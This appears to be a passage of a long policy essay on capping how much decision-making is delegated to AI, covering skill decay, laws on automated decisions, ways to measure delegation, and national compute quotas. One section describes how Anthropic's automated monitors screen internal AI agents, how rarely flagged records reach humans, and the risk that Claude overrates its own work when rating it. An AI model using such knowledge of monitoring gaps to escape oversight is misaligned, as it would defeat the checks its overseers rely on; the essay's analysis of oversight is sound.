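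If the effect is real, a cap on D would not have prevented it. The software only highlighted suspicious spots and the doctors still made the decisions, so D was zero throughout. Their detection rate fell even though they continued to do some examinations without the software.

Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact even if they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer. Those tasks are closer to the judgement that a delegation cap would be meant to protect.

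The difficulty of taking control back depends most directly on D. Suppose an organisation cuts its staff in line with the share of decisions people still make, and every decision takes the same time. If people then had to take everything back, each would have 1/(1 − D) times their usual work:

| Share delegated | Workload if people take everything back |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times normal |
| 40% | 1.7 times |
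| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Raising the share of critical decisions delegated to AI from 20% to 40% hardly changes the prospects for a quick return to human decision-making, but raising it from 80% to 95% makes a quick return nearly impossible. This calculation applies to people who can replace one another, such as the loan officers of one country. It means little for a whole economy, because spare teachers can't replace missing judges.

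Some delegated decisions also determine who makes later ones. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) models organisations in which each decision can change later permissions and how later decisions are routed. An AI system that chooses which benefit claims go to a human reviewer makes one kind of decision, but it controls how much human judgement the whole office exercises. The harm from such a decision doesn't simply add to the harm from other decisions, and no fixed weight describes it well.

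### The case for a cap

The best argument for a cap is that it would bind every competitor. A single bank can't preserve society's ability to manage without AI by keeping its loan officers if its rivals don't keep theirs. A cap would also cover the ordinary decisions that nobody wants to ban AI from making.

A cap would not require anyone to prove that a particular system is dangerous. If someone discovered a serious flaw in ten years, enough people would still be doing the work to take over from the AI. The workload figures support a cap where delegation is already high, because each further increase makes recovery much harder. By Weitzman's rule, a limit on quantity works well when the danger grows that quickly.

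The cap could cause many avoidable mistakes, though. Suppose AI makes mistakes in 3% of cases and people in 5%. If a 40% cap keeps 60,000 of 100,000 decisions a year in human hands, it leads to 1,200 extra mistakes a year. People wrongly refused a loan or given the wrong diagnosis would reasonably ask what the cap protects them from. Nobody knows the share at which recovery becomes too hard, and it surely differs between occupations. A cap of perhaps 80% within one occupation is therefore much easier to defend than one of 40% for the whole economy.

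### Sector limits and minimum human shares

Separate limits for each sector would apply the same formula to a smaller set of decisions. The weights would matter less, because loan applications resemble one another far more than they resemble prison sentences. Separate limits would also prevent any sector from becoming fully automated by using up another's share. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* supports the related idea that people should authorise each use of an AI system separately because their preferences differ between uses. Sector limits would not prevent every sector from relying on the same model, so regulators would need a separate limit on reliance on any one model.

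A minimum human share of 60% is the same as a cap of 40% on AI if every decision is made by either a person or an AI. But a regulator can design a minimum differently, for example by requiring staff to decide a random 10% of cases without seeing the AI's answer. Staff would then practise on hard cases as well as easy ones, and the organisation could compare their results with the AI's. However, people whose cases happened to be selected might get worse decisions than everyone else.

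A percentage also doesn't guarantee that many people stay in practice. A bank with 10,000 applications a year and a 10% human share has 1,000 for its officers. It could divide these among twenty officers or between just two, who could never take over the other 9,000. If the aim is to preserve skills, a rule about people may work better than a rule about decisions. American airline pilots, for instance, must have made three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days.

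### Complete bans on AI decisions

A government can also prohibit AI from settling any decision in a given class. The cap for that class is then zero, so no one has to weight the decisions or count the total, and splitting a decision into steps does not affect the limit. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends a tiered version in which AI has full autonomy over routine work such as data entry, while people keep final authority over crucial choices about life, safety and social justice. Several such rules exist, although most cover less than people commonly believe.

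The best known example concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. It is a political statement rather than a treaty. The American readout doesn't define human control or provide for inspections, and it doesn't mention AI that detects an attack or advises a president on how to respond.

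California's law on dismissals, SB 947, is much more detailed. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must also receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system.

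The law therefore still allows AI to be the main basis for firing someone. It doesn't define "primarily", but once somebody shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways. Some work under federal aviation and defence rules is exempt. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a version vetoed in 2025 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion.

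The European Union has the broadest rule, Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

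European regulators don't accept a token signature as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. The ruling shifted the focus somewhat from who signs a decision to what determines it.

The article's future is less certain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between member states dropped those changes, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, but the wider package was still under negotiation in July 2026. Britain has already replaced its own version of the article, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

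American states have added rules for other decisions. A California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that requires human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions. It also reports that the wording of such bills ranges from "review" and "meaningful review" to "oversight" and "significant oversight". A company operating in several states could use the same procedure and pass one of these tests but fail another.

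AI companies could reserve decisions for people in the same way. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies publish a list of decisions they will not delegate to AI, which might include approving a large training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents. Companies would also have to report every case in which an AI agent made such a decision anyway. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" in its research but has not said which ones.

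## Measuring how much decision-making is delegated

Suppose an AI system recommends an outcome in 1,000 benefit claims, and an official signs all 1,000 but changes 20. The delegated share is 0% if signing counts as deciding, and 98% if every unchanged recommendation counts as delegated. Under a 40% cap, the office could carry on as before by the first measure, but by the second it would have to return most of the decisions to officials.

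The level of agreement isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth. An official who studies and decides every claim, and reaches the AI's answer 980 times, leaves the same record as one who signs without reading and decides almost none.

### What a blind review adds

To separate these cases, somebody has to find out how often officials would disagree with the AI if they couldn't see its recommendation. Suppose officials working alone would disagree in a fraction b of claims. With the recommendation in front of them, they really decide a fraction r and accept the AI's answer in the rest. The fraction they change, c, is then r × b, so:

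delegated share = 1 − r = 1 − c/b

In the example c is 2%, and the delegated share depends entirely on b:

| Disagreement when officials can't see the recommendation | Delegated share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |

An office can measure b by having officials decide a random sample of claims before they see the AI's answer. The formula assumes that officials skip claims at random. If they read only the difficult claims and catch everything they would have changed, the formula gives a delegated share of zero, even though they read very few claims.

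Researchers can also alter some recommendations and see whether reviewers notice. Airports test staff this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An office that tried this with benefit claims would have to correct the planted errors before they affected anyone.

The time that reviewers spend is easier to record. A very short time can prove that a review was not real, but a long one can't prove that the reviewer read the file. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to weigh a medical claim. Cigna disputed the account and described the software as a simple sorting tool.

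### Override rates in courts and welfare offices

An experiment at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes close to measuring b. The court decides whether arrested people can go free on a signed promise to return or must pay cash bail, and a scoring formula recommends one or the other. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared 948 cases in which the court saw the recommendation with 943 in which it did not.

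The court's decision matched the recommendation in 76% of the cases where the court saw it and 70% of those where it didn't, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. With the unrounded rates, the formula gives a delegated share of about 19%, though sampling error alone could put it anywhere from roughly 5% to 32%. The share would be 0% if measured by who signed the decisions and 76% if measured by agreement. The recommendations did not detectably improve the court's accuracy. A court might rely more heavily on a modern AI system, since the scoring formula used here was much simpler.

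Polish job centres had a far lower override rate. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that staff changed the software's choice in 0.58% of cases, and suggested that they lacked time and feared criticism from supervisors. But without a blind sample, the delegated share could be almost anything. It would be 42% if staff working alone would have disagreed with the software in 1% of cases, and about 90% if they would have disagreed in 6%.

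Reviewers sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score for each family, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. These staff had other information about each case, which a reviewer who sees only the AI's output would not have.

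### Experiments with doctors and recruiters

Medical experiments show how strongly a wrong recommendation can influence an expert. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the 40 suggestions in the main set were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

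Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to stop people from relying on it too much. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. The trial was small and used written cases. The advice was also wrong unusually often, and doctors might learn to distrust it if they worked with it for longer.

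Some experts rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so access to them did not improve diagnoses on average. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), a review, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer alerts about prescriptions. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, and doctors who get used to dismissing them may miss the important ones. The override rate alone therefore does not show how carefully people review a computer's advice.

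Human reviewers may also become less careful as AI improves. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave 181 recruiters AI tools of different quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. If that holds more widely, each signature would reflect less human judgement with each new model, and counting signatures would not show the decline.

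### Europe's record of automated moderation

The largest official record of automated decisions is the European Commission's public Transparency Database, which covers online content. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons and send it to the database. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule it rests on and whether the platform used automated means. *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out that earlier transparency reports gave only totals for six months or more, whereas the database covers each decision and platforms update it continually.

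In the database, platforms report separately how they found the content and how they decided what to do about it. They classify the decision as fully automated, partly automated or not automated. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined 156 million statements from the database's first two months. Social media platforms used automated means to find and decide on most of the offending content, but X reported using only non-automated methods. TikTok also reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. The automated share across all platforms would therefore mostly reflect the platforms that report the most decisions.

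Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, checked 353 million statements from the first 100 days against the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent and that X's entries had the most problems. Platforms may have changed their moderation and reporting since 2023, but *Record Sufficiency* still describes large differences in what they submit. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites a later audit, *Big data, small answers*, whose subtitle states that the database falls short of its regulatory objectives.

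Even with perfect reporting, the database would not show what share of decisions is delegated, because it records restrictions but not decisions to leave content alone. Suppose software scans a million posts, removes 1,000 and passes 500 doubtful ones to moderators, who remove 100. The database receives 1,100 statements, 91% of them for automated removals. But the software also left up 998,500 posts without referring them to a moderator, and counting those, it made 99.95% of the decisions.

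### How Anthropic rates its own research

Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes the best-known series on delegation inside an AI company. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the series as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

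The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which found the standard American list of occupational tasks too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that level 0 means no AI involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works without anyone. As in the sign-off example, the delegated share depends on where a regulator draws the line:

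| Lowest level that counts as delegated | Share of work in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5, fully autonomous | 0% |
| 4, AI leads | 26% |
| 3, AI collaborates | More than 90% |

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic produced the ratings by first drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

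The index has an obvious weakness, which is that Claude judges its own work. If Claude tends to overrate its part in a project, the index will be too high, and a new version of Claude could change the index even if the work stayed the same. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. Surveys of staff may not be much better. METR (2026) criticized the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic survey on how staff used its models. METR's 2025 trial had shown how wrong such answers can be, since experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

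An AI's share of tasks can also rise without people giving up any of theirs. If staff do 100 tasks and Claude takes on 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 26% of the total, though the staff still do their original 100.

People still supervise, but most of the checking is automatic. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were at work at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. One monitoring system checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 a week and passed about 50 of those to people. Business Today reports that one or two records per thousand were flagged, which implies 50–100 million records a week, so people look at roughly one record in every one or two million through this route. Staff also supervise their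 own agents and review code, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck, which puts reviewers under pressure to approve changes faster.

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check such figures, but much of the evidence could stay secret. In an early example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. A regulator could demand the full evidence, but rival companies and the public would still have to take the result largely on trust.

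### What usage data can separate

Records of how people use AI cover many more occupations. Anthropic's Economic Index divides conversations with Claude into "automation", where the user hands over a task, and "augmentation", where the user and Claude work on it together. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) put the first result at 43% automation and 57% augmentation. On Claude's website and apps, augmentation was 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. These figures don't show delegation growing steadily, even though the models improved greatly over the year.

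Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate more. Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automation in a September 2025 report. PPC Land reports a sharp fall in early 2026 but attributes it to a change in how workflows were classified, so the figure is sensitive to the categories used.

Anthropic (2026) derives many of its measures by asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts. The categories, such as automation and augmentation, describe the style of a conversation, which can differ from who makes the decision. If a manager tells Claude to rank ten applicants, then interviews them all and ignores the ranking, the conversation looks like automation. It looks like augmentation if the manager discusses the applicants with Claude for an hour and then hires the one Claude prefers. The transcript usually ends before the decision is made. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic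 (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside these sessions, and it has started to survey users.

A separate Anthropic study of its programming tool, Claude Code, comes closer to measuring delegation. It examines who decides what within a session, using about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This is possible partly because programming sessions record both the instructions and the resulting code changes, which is a more complete record than most other jobs leave.

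### What could support a legal limit

Within one sector, a regulator could start by measuring the share of cases that no person handled, which auditors can check against a firm's logs. This measure suits lending and benefit claims, and would also suit content moderation if platforms had to record the posts they leave up.

Blind samples could then test whether the remaining cases received a real review. Suppose a lender's staff change 2% of the AI's recommendations. Other staff decide a sample of 300 applications without seeing the recommendations, and they disagree with the AI on 30, or 10%. The best estimate of the delegated share is then 80%, with a range of about 70–85% from the sampling error in the 10%. That is precise enough to show a breach of a 40% cap, and a large lender could easily review 300 applications.

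The method is much less useful when people and AI nearly always agree. If they disagree in only six of the 300 cases in the blind sample, the delegated share could be anything from zero to about 45%. A regulator would need several thousand blind decisions to narrow that range, and even then the result would depend on a few unusual cases.

None of these measures could produce a total for a whole economy. The bail trial gives a share of court decisions, Anthropic's index a share of one company's research work, and the Economic Index a share of conversations with one company's models. An average of the three would be meaningless. Most organisations also keep no list of their decisions, so statisticians would have nothing to sample from. They could survey managers nationally about how much they delegate, but METR's experience with staff surveys suggests that the answers would be unreliable. The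 answers could still reveal a broad trend, but a court could not use them to fine a firm.

### How firms would respond to a cap

A lender with 100,000 applications a year and a 40% cap on delegated decisions must have people decide at least 60,000 of them. Reviewing those applications properly, at 20 minutes each, would take 20,000 hours a year, or about twelve full-time staff. Signing them without review, at six seconds each, would take 100 hours. If the cap counted any signed application as a human decision, the lender would report the same delegated share either way, and a lender that paid for real reviews would have higher costs than rivals that didn't.

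A minimum override rate would be just as easy to satisfy. Managers could tell staff to change one recommendation in twenty, perhaps by adjusting a loan by a few euros. If those changes counted, the lender with a 2% override rate would move to 5%, and its estimated delegated share would fall from 80% to 50%. Auditors would have to check whether the changes mattered.

Blind samples are harder to game, but a firm could still train its reviewers on the AI's past decisions until they gave the same answers on their own. If their disagreement fell from 10% to 4%, the estimated share would again drop to 50%. This could also happen without intent to cheat, because people who work beside an AI for years may come to judge as it does. Measured delegation would then fall as independent human judgement disappeared. To guard against this, a regulator could use blind reviewers from outside the firm, ideally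 people who don't work with the same system, though they would become scarcer as more firms adopted it.

Firms might also use reviewers to absorb blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. A loan officer with six seconds per file is in that position. Making reviewers personally liable for bad approvals could therefore punish the wrong people. It might also discourage overrides, since following the AI is usually easier to defend afterwards.

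A stricter rule would count every case as delegated unless the firm could show, on samples the regulator chose, that its reviewers had the time, evidence and authority to change the outcome. California's corroboration rule for dismissals is a step towards this. Under the stricter rule, firms could not reduce their count by having reviewers sign off on decisions without really reviewing them, but they would also lose much of the saving that led them to use AI.

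## Whether governments and companies would accept a cap

A cap on the world's compute would not limit anyone until governments agreed how to divide it. Dividing it would be even harder than dividing a carbon budget, because the United States has most of the AI chips but only about 4% of the world's population.

### Three ways to divide the same chips

Suppose a treaty froze the total at the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 72% of recent AI compute went to the United States and about 10% to China. Governments could divide the total by these holdings (the nearest measure of past use), by population, or equally among the 193 members of the United Nations:

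| H100-equivalents | Present holdings | Population | Equal national shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million | 0.8 million | 0.1 million |
| China | 2.0 million | 3.4 million | 0.1 million |
| All other countries together | 3.6 million | 15.7 million | 19.8 million |

If a cap were divided according to current holdings, each country would keep what it has, so China would have to accept a seventh of the American total for as long as the cap lasted. If it were divided by population, the United States would lose 94% of its chips and India would get about 3.5 million. If every country got an equal share, the United States and China would each lose at least 95% of their chips, while Tuvalu would receive about ten chips for each of its roughly 10,000 inhabitants.

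The baseline year matters too. The world's stock has recently grown 2.6× a year, so a country that began building last year would get very little under an earlier baseline. A future baseline would give every government a reason to buy chips before that year, just as the mackerel countries have a reason to keep their catches high.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether a chip counts toward the total of the country where it is located or the country where its owner is based. An American company might own chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company, and all three countries could argue that the chips belong in another country's total.

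Trading allowances between countries would reduce the losses. Under the population rule, the United States could keep its chips by buying about 13.6 million allowances. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 a year each, that would cost $68 billion a year, and some of the money would go to China, which would have 1.4 million allowances to spare. Congress seems very unlikely to approve that.

A compromise could give equal weight to holdings and population. The American share would then be 38%, or 7.6 million chips out of 20 million. If the cap were 38 million, the United States could keep every chip it has with the same 38% share. A growing cap therefore makes it easier to change the shares, though it also restrains AI less.

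### The American rule that gave countries chip quotas

The United States came close to imposing national compute quotas in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) describes the rule as a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. American companies design most of these chips, so the US government can regulate their sale almost anywhere.

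The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency, justified its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by the danger that advanced models would help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems or run mass surveillance. The administration also had a commercial aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

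The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy chips without a national limit. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none. All other countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Saudi Arabia, received a quota.

The caps were measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count toward the cap.

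Companies could also get their own allocations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for an approved company would no longer count against the host country's quota. The largest approved companies had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and could put at most 7% in any other single country. A company with a million H100s could therefore install 70,000 of them in a country whose quota was 50,000.

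The rule divided compute without capping the total, since the United States and its allies could keep buying. It also gave countries equal shares regardless of population. India and Malta each received 50,000 chips, or one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta.

Nvidia and Oracle objected that the quotas would cost American companies sales and push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft asked for an end to the limits on friendly countries. The European Commission complained that the rule split the EU's single market by giving ten members unlimited access and the other seventeen quotas. Defenders replied that few countries would need 50,000 chips soon, that China could not make enough to replace American supply, and that quotas would make smuggling through third countries harder.

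The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The formal repeal took another eighteen months and described the rule as one that "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). As a result, nobody knows whether the quotas would have worked.

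Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

The rule that replaced the quotas in November 2026 targets this leakage. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will give companies based in China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Exporters also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for American companies operating there.

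The new rule sets no national quotas. Its threshold applies to a single data centre or linked group, so ten unconnected centres could apparently each rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. Both administrations have been willing to limit other countries' compute, but neither has proposed a quota for the United States.

### Why a country might exceed a cap that others keep

Imagine two rival countries that have agreed on a cap. If one secretly exceeds it, that country gains a military and commercial lead worth A. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe by p, and the catastrophe would cost it L. With probability q, the rival finds out and imposes a penalty, F. Exceeding the cap pays if:

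A > pL + qF

Suppose exceeding the cap would gain a country 100 but add a 10% chance of losing 400. The expected loss is 40, so without a penalty the country expects a net gain of 60 and exceeds the cap. A penalty of 200 would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 30%, because at 30% the expected penalty is also 60.

If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,200, the added risk is an expected loss of 120, and the country does better to comply even without a penalty. But that holds only while its rival complies. If the rival is already racing, and the country would lose 150 by falling behind but add only five percentage points of risk by joining, an expected loss of 60, it does better to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, much as in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments with a known threshold.

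A government in this position should comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 82% likely to comply, because racing leaves it 20 worse off overall if the rival complies and 90 better off if the rival races. If racing against a rival that complies also brought an expected penalty of 40, the threshold would drop to 60%. Monitoring therefore helps even when neither side wants to cheat.

The two governments must also agree that the danger is real. If one believes that exceeding the cap adds 2% to the risk instead of 10%, its expected loss falls from 120 to 24, and it would exceed the cap unless the expected penalty were more than 76.

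Members of a compute treaty could create such a penalty by refusing to sell chips to violators, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. This would be a serious threat to most countries, because few companies can make advanced chips, but a much weaker one to China. Trump said in November that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

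A threat to stop chip sales also works only while those sales continue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If it passed, Washington could no longer offer those chips as a reward for joining a treaty. The two governments don't seem to be discussing such a bargain. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they kept export controls out of their AI talks in September.

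China would also need a way to penalize the United States. It could withhold minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States. Either country would hurt its own exporters by carrying out its threat, which makes the threat less credible.

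### How AI differs from ozone

The Montreal Protocol worked partly because its members had little reason to cheat. Like CFCs, compute is made by only a few companies, but it shares almost none of the other features that helped the protocol work.

| | CFCs | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few dozen companies at most | A handful of chip designers and even fewer advanced factories |
| Substitutes | Producers could sell replacements | Nothing replaces a more capable model |
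| Cost of restraint | $21 billion for the United States, by an official estimate | Unknown, possibly trillions of dollars |
| Gain from acting alone | Large for the United States | Small if rivals continue |
| Military value | Minor | High |

Unlike DuPont, Nvidia would have no substitute to sell. If the world froze its stock at 20 million H100-equivalents and chips lasted five years, manufacturers would sell about 4 million a year as replacements. Without a cap, they would sell more than 30 million in the next year at recent growth rates.

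Companies that already own many chips might be less opposed to a cap, because a freeze would make their chips scarcer and let them charge higher rent, although it would also prevent them from expanding. Developers that rent most of their compute would pay more.

Armed forces used ozone-depleting halons to put out fires in aircraft and tanks, but they could recycle old stocks and never expected the chemicals to decide a war. The 2025 US export rule, by contrast, cited an intelligence assessment that AI could enable advanced military applications. A government that believes this will worry about a rival secretly exceeding the cap, even by a small amount.

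### What leaders and voters supported in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They didn't ask for a pause or name a limit.

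The signatories also disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed too. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. None of these is a ceiling on total compute. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei conceded a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach. Trump rejected a slowdown the same weekend, saying that America had to stay ahead of China.

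Later that month, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary and concerns internal controls and audits. A former national security official, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, pointed out that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt these measures. They promised only to meet regularly to set standards.

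The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Several experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than an exchange of information. Maria Cantwell and 16 other members of Congress wanted a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

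After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". This was a clear change from September, but KJZZ reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. Trump also promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Another bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. As the law firm describes them, these bills would stop particular kinds of development without capping the total.

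None of the statements, agreements and bills above endorses a numerical cap on total compute. The proposed numbers come from researchers such as Kokotajlo and colleagues, who can't impose them.

The public is more worried than the government. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports that majorities in every party, age group and gender said "too fast". In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

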